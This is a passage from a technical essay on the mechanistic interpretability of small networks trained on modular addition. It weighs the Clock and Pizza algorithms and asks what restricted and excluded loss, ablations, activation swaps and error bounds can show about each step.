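Each wave has the same value at a+b as at s, the remainder of a+b, so replacing s with a+b in the formula gives only a constant and sum terms. The proof uses no facts about embeddings, attention or neurons, and it applies equally to a lookup table of all pairs.

A network that adds correctly, with similar confidence on every pair, comes close to meeting the condition, so its logits will consist mostly of sum terms even if it uses no trigonometry. The notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* make a similar point about the readout from the neurons. The readout shows that the network has computed a+b by the end, which was already clear from its good performance, but it doesn't show how.

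Even the formula for the final logits follows from little more than the symmetry of the task. If an answer's logit depends only on its error, a+b−c, and is the same for errors of +x and −x, then the sine terms vanish and the logits are a constant plus a weighted sum of the 56 functions cos(w_k(a+b−c)). Correct addition does not explain why the main network gives appreciable weight to only five of these functions.

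### How much sparsity adds

Sparsity is informative because a network can add correctly without it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned essentially all the available frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

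However, sparsity does not show that a network uses Fourier multiplication. For any network whose logits are a sum of equal cosines, the number of random frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. At modulus 113, four random frequencies with cosines of height 1 provably give a lead above 0.4 at least half the time. This result concerns only the output, so it applies to any method of producing those cosines.

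### The Pizza algorithm

A known alternative is the Pizza algorithm, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found in transformers with constant attention. These networks always give a and b the same attention, so the attention layer simply adds their embeddings. For each frequency k, the algorithm works as follows:

1. **Encode the inputs.** Place a and b on a circle at the angles w_k a and w_k b, as in Fourier multiplication.
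2. **Average.** Take the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w_k(a−b)/2) times the point at the angle w_k(a+b)/2.
3. **Double the angle.** Use absolute values to turn the midpoint into approximately |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| times the point at the angle w_k(a+b).
4. **Read out and add.** Compare the result with each answer's point on the circle, then add the scores over the frequencies.

When the cosine in step 2 is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction from the angle w_k(a+b)/2. Doubling the midpoint's angle turns this half-turn difference into a full turn, so the final angle is correct whether the cosine is positive or negative.

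Absolute values can double an angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. A ReLU network can compute them easily, since |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For 2 + 3 at frequency 14, the midpoint is (−0.34, 0.86), at an angle of 111.5°. The simplest version of step 3 turns that angle into 222.6°, close to the correct angle of 223.0°.

Trained networks spread the doubling over many neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed that the neurons at each frequency approximate an integral:

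∫ ReLU[ cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ) ] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full turn of the phase φ. Each neuron contributes one value of φ, and its output phase is twice its input phase. In their main network, approximating the integral with these neurons gave an error of only 3% to 5%.

The complete Pizza logits are

Σ over key k of |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The factor containing a−b, which Fourier multiplication lacks, comes from adding the inputs before the first nonlinear step. Zhong and colleagues proved that any combination of waves in a and b that treats the inputs alike contains the factor cos(w_k(a−b)/2).

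### Why a Pizza network passes both tests

The extra factor has its own Fourier series. With θ = w_k(a−b), it is

|cos(θ/2)| = 2/π + (4/(3π)) cos θ − (4/(15π)) cos 2θ + …

The first three coefficients are about 0.64, 0.42 and −0.08. Multiplying the constant 2/π by cos(w_k(a+b−c)) gives an ordinary key-frequency sum term. None of the other products contains a sum term.

Restriction therefore leaves exactly the logits of Fourier multiplication, scaled to 64%, and the right answer has the highest logit on every pair. The restricted loss cannot exceed the full loss, because restriction here only averages the logits over pairs with the same right answer. So when Nanda and colleagues restricted the main network's logits and the loss dropped, that was no evidence against a Pizza algorithm.

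The table shows the right answer's logit in an ideal Pizza network with the main network's five frequencies:

| Difference between a and b | Full logit | Restricted logit | Excluded logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.18 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 2.42 | 3.18 | −0.76 |
| 8 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 0.38 |

After exclusion, the right answer's logit is positive on some pairs and negative on others, and it averages to zero over all pairs. For each pair, the excluded logits of the 113 answers also average to zero, so the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is at least ln 113. The average excluded loss is therefore at least the chance loss of 4.73, whatever the amplitude of the cosines. A random training set would give nearly the same result.

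An ideal Pizza network thus has a low restricted loss and a high excluded loss, just like a network that uses Fourier multiplication.

### What the discarded logits could reveal

The evidence of a Pizza algorithm is in the part of the logits that restriction deletes. The largest deleted part comes from the second term of the series:

cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = ½ [ cos(w_k(2a−c)) + cos(w_k(2b−c)) ]

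In an ideal Pizza network, the logits contain waves in a alone and b alone, at twice the key frequency. These waves account for 18% of the variance in the logits, while the sum terms account for 81%. Restricted loss discards these waves, even in its 40-component version, unless the doubled frequency is also a key frequency.

The deleted waves also raise the outputs for two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, which are 4 and 6 for 2 + 3. He et al. derived the same false peaks for networks that use all frequencies equally and whose neurons square their inputs. These peaks are half as tall as the correct one, or a third as tall if the neurons take absolute values instead.

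Zhong and colleagues used a simpler test, distance irrelevance, which uses only the correct answer's logit. It compares that logit's variation among pairs with the same a−b to its variation across all pairs. A low value means that most of the variation comes from a−b, as in a Pizza network. Their example with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

The published results on the main network count against an ideal Pizza algorithm. Five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the network's logits, well above the 81% they would explain if it used that algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also found no single-input waves of appreciable size there.

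Even so, a network can use the Pizza algorithm internally while its logits show little sign of it. Yip and colleagues found that, in a constant-attention transformer at modulus 59, the Fourier multiplication formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. Each neuron also responded weakly to twice its main frequency, which added a term proportional to −cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)). This term counteracts the second term of the Pizza series and helps the right answer most when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

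If the two terms cancelled exactly, the Fourier multiplication formula would explain 99% of the variance and the Pizza formula 82%, which is close to the measured values. A close fit to five cosines therefore rules out the ideal Pizza logits, but not a Pizza algorithm with this correction.

The main network may contain a hint of such a correction. The sixth frequency in its embedding, 31, is equivalent to twice the key frequency 41, because 82 and 31 add to 113. Zhong and colleagues found similar pairs of circles in the embedding of their Pizza example. The match could easily be a coincidence, since five of the 51 non-key frequencies are doubles of key frequencies.

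The ambiguity also makes it harder to tell when the circuit formed. In one network with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. Restricted and excluded loss could miss this change because both algorithms put sum terms into the logits. The two curves show when those terms start to matter, which could be before the network reaches its final algorithm.

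### The five steps

The table sets out what the losses can establish about each step of Fourier multiplication:

| Step | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encode a and b as waves | No test of the embedding | No test of the embedding |
| 2. Multiply the waves | No test, since averaging and absolute values can also give a low loss | No test, since a Pizza network also has a high loss |
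| 3. Form the sum terms | Shows that they are sufficient in the logits, not where they arise | Shows that they are necessary in the logits, not where they arise |
| 4. Read out against c | Shows that the coefficients favour the right answer, not that they follow cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) | No test of how the coefficients vary with c |
| 5. Add over frequencies | Shows that the key frequencies together are sufficient | Shows that they are necessary as a group, or one by one if removed separately |

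The encoding in step 1 is uncertain because correct answers do not guarantee the simple circles of Fourier multiplication. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings. Others had patterns such as lines or more complicated curves. The criterion was strict, requiring each of the four largest components of the embedding to be almost a pure wave, so some of the rejected networks may still have used waves.

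The losses only partly test step 5. A Fourier transform can split any logits into frequencies, so the split does not show that the network has a separate circuit for each frequency.

### The rest of the original case

Nanda and colleagues did not rest their explanation on these two losses. They gave four lines of evidence, and the logit ablations were one part of the fourth:

- periodic patterns in the weights and activations
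- sum terms that W_L reads from the neurons
- attention heads and neurons that closely follow simple combinations of waves at one frequency
- ablations, including some inside the network.

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" first argues for the algorithm, then introduces restricted and excluded loss to measure progress towards it during training. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the losses as if they were meant to prove every step.

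The second and third lines of evidence examine the network's internals, but they also leave some doubt about whether it multiplies. For each of the ten directions that W_L reads, a single sum term explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neuron signal. An ideal Pizza network would reach only 81%, but one with Yip and colleagues' correction could reach 99%.

The evidence from individual neurons has a similar gap. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron by a degree-2 polynomial, which contains waves in a and b and products of two waves. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. But if a ReLU neuron received only cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b), with no earlier multiplication, the single-input waves and same-frequency products would still explain about 96% of its variance, because the bend in the ReLU itself creates products. A good polynomial fit therefore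 shows that products are present after the ReLU, but not that an earlier layer multiplied anything.

Yip and colleagues describe the MLP as a black box that earlier work had left unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had identified its inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza different algorithms?

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Nanda and colleagues say that the attention and MLP layers together produce the sum terms. Zhong and colleagues define the Clock more narrowly, with attention doing the multiplication, so the point at the angle w_k(a+b) already exists before the MLP. A network could fit the broader description without fitting the narrower one.

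*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the narrower Clock does not occur naturally. It starts from neurons whose input to the ReLU is a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency. If each neuron's two waves have the same phase, the inputs to a group of such neurons form a flat disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, so neither case gives the Clock's circle.

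They tested this on Zhong and colleagues' example networks. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the group of neurons they examined. They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures on addition modulo 59 and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. With both ordinary and constant attention, these pairs clustered around a = b. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, these two architectures differed by 0.03. Each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

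This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer are more alike than their names suggest, but they are not identical. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also received waves in a+b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. Another test compares how an answer's logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In that test, the two architectures differed by 0.77 on the same measure, although some individual networks overlapped. The experiments also used 90% of the pairs for training and much weaker weight decay than Nanda and colleagues did, so they do not establish how the main network works.

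McCracken and colleagues unify the algorithms at a more abstract level, treating the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same plan. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several smaller moduli. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, but each wave can still pick out a group of answers near its peaks. Combining a few frequencies leaves one answer that belongs to every group.

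If the claim is only that a network combines a few frequencies in this way, the Pizza algorithm is no longer a counterexample, and the two losses test much of the claim. They still do not test the more specific claim that the network multiplies waves using trigonometric identities. The 2025 results make this objection more serious, because the main network itself may average points on a circle before its neurons act, and neither loss would reveal it.

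## Interventions that reach the intermediate steps

To find out how a network produces its sum terms, researchers have to change something before the logits and see how the answer changes. Nanda and colleagues did this at several points in the main network. Their results all fit Fourier multiplication, but most would also fit the Pizza algorithm, in which the network averages the two inputs' points on a circle before any nonlinear step. Swapping activations between inputs could distinguish the two algorithms, but nobody appears to have published such swaps for a small modular-addition network.

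### Why explained variance is not enough

Much of the evidence about the network's internals measures how much of an activation's variance a formula explains. A high share shows that the formula resembles the activation, but not that the network uses the part the formula describes or can do without the rest.

A formula that matches a wave on 99% of input pairs but has the wrong sign on the other 1% still explains about 96% of the variance, yet a network that relied on it could get that 1% wrong. A wave that is easy to describe can also go unused, as is largely true of the sixth frequency in the main network's embedding.

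An intervention replaces the activation with the formula and measures the loss. Nguyen did not take this step for multiplication, but Nanda and colleagues did for addition, starting from a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷:

| Change to the main network | Loss after | Step tested | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the attention sigmoid with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 2, multiply | Whether the network needs attention's products |
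| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 2, multiply | Whether attention or the ReLU makes the products |
| Keep only the neurons' sum terms | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | 3, form sum terms | How the sum terms arise |
| Keep only the ten readout directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 4, read out | How the values along them arise |
| Keep everything except those ten directions | 5.27 | 4, read out | The same |

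### Encoding the inputs

None of these changes alters the embedding, where step 1 takes place. Zhong and colleagues edited the embedding directly in their two example networks at modulus 59. They found the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which come in pairs that each contain one circle of numbers. They then deleted everything except one or more of these circles, which they call circle isolation.

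With three circles left, the ordinary-attention example still answered every pair correctly, while the constant-attention example's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. Its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a−b, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. When two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information about their sum. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the one-circle logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

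Circle isolation tests whether the circles are sufficient, and the pattern of errors gives information about the next step. The equivalent experiment on the main network would keep only the five key frequencies in W_E. Sager and colleagues filtered input frequencies this way at modulus 31, but in networks without attention.

### Multiplying in the attention layer

Each of the main network's attention heads gives a weight A to a and almost exactly 1 − A to b. If V(a) and V(b) are the vectors that the head would copy from the two positions, its output is

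½ [V(a) + V(b)] + (A − ½) [V(a) − V(b)]

The first part only averages the inputs. The second can multiply them, because A also depends on a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that A − ½ is close to a difference of two waves at a single frequency. If V is a wave at the same frequency, and the phases match, the second part is proportional to

(cos α − cos β)² = 1 − cos(α+β) − cos(α−β) + ½ (cos 2α + cos 2β)

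where α and β are the angles w_k a and w_k b. The product contains the sum term that Fourier multiplication needs, along with a difference term of the same size and waves at twice the frequency. Later layers have to remove or ignore these extra terms.

The weight A is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of its input, so the dependence could be complicated. Replacing the curve with its best straight-line fit made the second part an exact product of two differences and slightly lowered the loss. The network therefore works when attention only multiplies, though it might also work if attention did not multiply at all.

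The description of the four heads suggests that attention multiplies at only two of the five key frequencies. One head forms products at frequency 35 and another at 52. The other two both have attention patterns at frequency 42, but their attention weights on a sum to about one and they copy nearly the same vectors, so their products cancel and together they only add the two inputs. If this description is complete, the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come mainly from the ReLU neurons, after an averaging step like the one in the Pizza algorithm.

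Fixing every attention weight at one half would test this, because it would remove all of attention's products and keep the averages. The sum terms at frequencies 35 and 52 should then weaken most, while those at the other three frequencies should remain largely intact.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which attention may do more of the computation. The model receives images of two letters that stand for numbers modulo 23 and generates an image of the letter for their sum. At the input to the feedforward layer, before its nonlinear function, single-input waves had largely disappeared and products of two waves dominated, so attention must have formed those products. However, the evidence that the model uses the products to add comes from projections and explained variance,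 not from experiments that changed the products.

### Multiplying in the neurons

Nanda and colleagues replaced the activation of each of the 433 neurons dominated by one frequency with its polynomial approximation. The loss rose by 3%, which corresponds to shrinking the right answer's lead by about 0.03 logit units out of 16. The other frequencies in these neurons therefore barely affect the answer.

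An ideal Pizza network would pass the same test. As with restricted loss, only the scaled-down logits of Fourier multiplication would remain, so the loss could not rise.

Nanda and colleagues left the remaining 79 neurons unchanged. In Balcells's version of the test, the loss fell slightly, from 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.87 × 10⁻⁷, when he kept those neurons, and rose to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ when he dropped them. The neurons therefore help, but the network can answer without them.

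Those 79 neurons could also show what attention contributes. According to Balcells, they seem to be active on every input. A ReLU that is always active passes its input through unchanged, so it cannot multiply anything. Any sum terms in these neurons must therefore come from the attention layer, and measuring those terms at each frequency would be a simple way to check the account of the four heads.

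### Sum terms and readout directions

Keeping only the neurons' sum terms cut the loss by 77%. This is almost the same calculation as restricted loss, so it is barely a separate test of the MLP. The projection combines values across input pairs and W_L combines them across neurons, and both are linear, so their order makes no difference. If every neuron keeps its sum terms at all five key frequencies, W_L produces the same logits as projecting the logits directly, apart from the constant and the small contribution of the skip connection. This explains why the loss of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ is so close to the 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ of the five fitted cosines.

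The readout test has a similar limitation. Neuron activity outside the ten directions barely affects the output of W_L, so keeping only those directions has to preserve most of the logits, and removing them has to destroy most of the logits, whatever the neurons compute. The two results confirm that the answer reaches the output through ten directions, but they do not test how the neurons set the values along those directions.

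### Interchange interventions

Deleting an activation can also put a network into a state that it never reaches on a real input. For example, setting the skip connection around the main network's attention heads to zero raised the loss to 19.1, far above chance. At the equals sign, where the network gives its answer, this connection carries the same vector for every input pair, so it contains no information about a or b. The loss rose because the MLP needs that fixed offset to work properly.

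An interchange intervention avoids this because, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains, the replacement is always a value that the network reaches on some actual input. The method, also known as activation patching or resampling ablation, runs the network on a source pair, records an internal quantity, and inserts the recorded value while the network processes a base pair. Copying the skip connection from any source pair would change nothing, as it should, because the skip connection is constant across inputs.

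The combination of inserted and original activations can still be unusual, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Its main advantage is that it tests whether the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer, whereas an ablation usually tests only whether it predicts that the loss will rise or stay the same. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) scores a hypothesis by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

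### A worked swap

Take (10, 20) as the base pair and (50, 60) as the source. Their sums are 30 and 110. Fourier multiplication makes three predictions.

Each of the five key frequencies represents the sum as an angle, w_k(a+b), and two of the ten readout directions carry the angle's cosine and sine. Copying all ten values from the source should change the answer from 30 to 110. This is a weak test of the algorithm because W_L reads almost nothing else, so the swap copies nearly the entire source output.

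Replacing the encoding of a = 10 with that of 50 should change the output to 50 + 20 = 70. Swapping the whole embedding vector would prove little, since it amounts to running the network on (50, 20). Swapping only the waves at the five key frequencies would test whether those waves encode the number. With (50, 60) as the source, replacing b instead also gives 10 + 60 = 70. A source of (50, 61) would distinguish the two inputs, because replacing b would then give 71.

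**One frequency.** If the logits are a sum of cosines of height h, copying only frequency k's phase changes the logit of each answer c by

h [ cos(w_k(110−c)) − cos(w_k(30−c)) ]

This is a much stricter prediction, since it fixes the change in all 113 logits. The table uses a height of 6.8 for every frequency:

| Frequency swapped | Angle between 30 and 110 | Fall in the logit of 30 and rise in that of 110 |
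|---|---|---|
| 14 | 31.9° | 1.0 |
| 35 | 79.6° | 5.6 |
| 41 | 9.6° | 0.1 |
| 42 | 95.6° | 7.5 |
| 52 | 66.9° | 4.1 |

Swapping frequency 52 should produce changes across all the answers that form a single wave in c with a height of 7.5. Answer 14, for example, should gain 7.4 units, more than answer 110. Answer 30 should stay on top whichever single frequency is swapped, because the other four still favour it. Swapping frequencies 42 and 52 together should put answer 110 ahead of answer 30.

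Frequency 41 hardly responds because 30 and 110 lie at almost the same point on its circle. A proper experiment would use many source pairs, so that each frequency gets some large changes. It would also use the height measured for each frequency in the trained network.

### Swaps that separate the Clock from the Pizza

The pairs (10, 20) and (50, 60) both have a difference of −10, so the Pizza algorithm's extra factor, |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, is the same for both. Copying all the phases from one pair to the other therefore would not reveal this factor. A second source with the same sum as (50, 60) but a different a−b, such as (55, 55), would help. The readout values from (50, 60) and (55, 55) are interchangeable in a Clock network, but in an ideal Pizza network the frequency-52 values from (55, 55) are 3.2 times as large as those from (50, 60).

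Causal scrubbing makes this comparison systematic. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method replaces activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. For the Clock, any two input pairs with the same modular sum are equivalent after step 3, so replacing the readout values of (10, 20) with those of (15, 15) or (72, 71) should leave the logits unchanged. In an ideal Pizza network with cosines of height 1, the right answer's logit would instead rise from 3.02 to 5 with the first replacement and fall to 2.42 with the second.

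A Pizza network that corrects its logits, like those of Yip and colleagues, could obscure most of this difference after the MLP, so it is better to intervene before the MLP. For every pair (a, b), the attention output splits into an additive part, which is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, and an interaction part, which is the remainder. Averaging the outputs over all b for each a, and over all a for each b, gives the additive part.

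The strict version of the Clock, in which attention does the multiplying, and the Pizza algorithm make these predictions for the base (10, 20) and source (50, 60):

| What the source replaces | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of a | 70 | 70 |
| Whole attention output | 110 | 110 |
| Interaction part only | 110 | 30 |
| Additive part only | 30 | 110 |
| All ten readout values | 110 | 110 |

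Only the third and fourth swaps distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, because they test where the multiplication happens. A network that averages in attention and multiplies in its ReLU neurons would produce the results in the Pizza column even if its final logits matched the Clock formula exactly. The main network may give a mixed result, since its attention seems to multiply at two frequencies and average at three.

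### Searching for the right directions

After the MLP, W_L identifies the directions to swap. Before the MLP, the relevant directions may be spread across many dimensions of the activation vector. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments*, looks for them by using gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the intervention as rotating the base and source activations, swapping part of the rotated vector, and rotating back. The search adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the answers the hypothesis predicts.

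A successful search on modular addition would not be enough to establish that the model uses the Clock algorithm. At each frequency, the Clock represents the sum as a point in two dimensions, but the Pizza algorithm's midpoint is also two-dimensional, and swapping either could change the answer to 110. Telling them apart would also require swaps between input pairs with the same sum but different a−b, which change the length of the midpoint but not the Clock's point. Training the rotation on some pairs and scoring it on others would guard against overfitting.

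### What researchers have run so far

No published study appears to have used phase swaps, distributed alignment search or causal scrubbing to test Fourier multiplication in a small network trained on modular addition, though several recent experiments come close to doing so.

*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) copies attention-head outputs between two inputs in networks trained on modular arithmetic. Copying had an effect only at the final position, where the network answers, and the most important heads had similar scores across five training runs. The experiment measures the change in the correct answer's score or probability, which shows which heads matter. Testing the algorithm would also require checking whether the output becomes the particular sum expected from the swap.

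In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) intervened on Fourier terms inside two-block transformers at modulus 47. In each of 12 runs, Yang compared the network's last checkpoint before generalisation with the first one after it.

Removing selected frequencies from the first attention layer's output did more damage after generalisation than before, by 2.79 bits per example on unseen pairs and 1.09 bits on training pairs. For scale, a perfect answer scores 5.55 bits better than a guess. Yang then removed the same frequencies and restored normal activations at every combination of four later points. In all 12 runs, the second block's MLP carried more of the effect than the other three points combined.

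This is strong causal evidence that the frequencies matter inside the network, well before the logits. But the intervention removes other waves at the same frequencies along with the sum terms, so the damage does not isolate the multiplication step. Yang also replaced activations with those from other inputs, but used this as a baseline for measuring lost performance and did not predict a new sum. Yang explicitly does not assign a Fourier operation to any one component.

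*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) used distributed alignment search on a task about the order of tokens and found a single direction for which 96% of swaps succeeded. It did not apply this method to modular addition, where it only measured how strongly the activations contained each frequency.

Language models offer a better example of swaps that should produce predictable new answers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) copied neuron activations between ordinary addition and subtraction problems. "Modular" in its title refers to separate circuits for separate digits. Swapping the neurons for the hundreds digit should produce an answer with the source problem's hundreds digit and the base problem's other digits. The study checks whether this hybrid becomes more likely while other hybrids stay unlikely. The encoding swap in modular addition follows the same logic, with 70 as the hybrid.

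### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues also tested the multiplication step by measuring how the logit for an answer c responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. Their metric, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network adds the embeddings first, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. The two gradients are therefore identical, and their similarity is 1. In an ideal Clock with one frequency, the gradient for a points at the angle w_k(c−b) and the gradient for b at w_k(c−a). Their similarity is cos(w_k(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. For the pair (10, 20) at frequency 52, it would be −0.80.

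The constant-attention example scored 99.4%, almost exactly the Pizza value. The ordinary-attention example scored 33.4%, which is too low for pure addition of the embeddings but well above the ideal Clock's zero. If attention both averages and multiplies, the score should be intermediate, although other departures from the ideal Clock could also raise it.

The exact definition of distance irrelevance, in terms of the right answer's logit, is:

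distance irrelevance = average standard deviation among pairs with the same a−b / standard deviation over all pairs

An ideal Pizza network scores 0, but the score is undefined for an ideal Clock because its right-answer logit never varies, which makes the formula 0/0. In a real network close to the Clock, the measure therefore reflects the source of small remaining variations in that logit.

Zhong and colleagues treat a low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and use a high gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock. Inferring a Clock from a high distance irrelevance is less reliable. Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in all their networks, far above the 0.6 cutoff for a Pizza, but those networks have no attention, so they cannot multiply in attention heads as a Clock does. A high value rules out the ideal Pizza's logits but does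 not show where the network multiplies.

### Checking the ReLU layer with a proof

To check their account of the ReLU neurons as approximating an integral, Yip and colleagues derived a bound on the approximation error from the weights, without running the network on every input pair:

1. Write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The first part is linear and adds nothing to the integral, so the bound concerns the second.
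2. Treat each neuron as a rectangle under a curve. Its weights set the width, and the curve's value at the neuron's phase sets the height.
3. Use the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2 to limit how far it can stray from each rectangle.
4. Add up these limits, plus an allowance for neurons whose output phase is not exactly twice the input phase.

The bound holds for every a, b and c at once, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of weights. For the four key frequencies of the main network, it guarantees an error below 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the measured error is 3% to 5%. The bound is much looser because the proof cannot account for errors in neighbouring rectangles cancelling out.

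The analysis was repeated on 150 more networks, for a total of 151. In 100 of these, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and for 295 of these the measured errors were all below 10%. The median bound for this group was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound. He et al. found the same doubling of phases in trained ReLU networks at modulus 23, so the pattern is not limited to one set-up.

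Such a bound tests the mechanism more directly than explained variance does, because it would be much weaker if the phases were not doubled or were bunched together. It limits only the error of the ReLU layer and does not guarantee that every answer is correct. It applies to networks with constant attention, so extending it to the main network would also require a bound on the attention heads, including the two that appear to perform multiplication.
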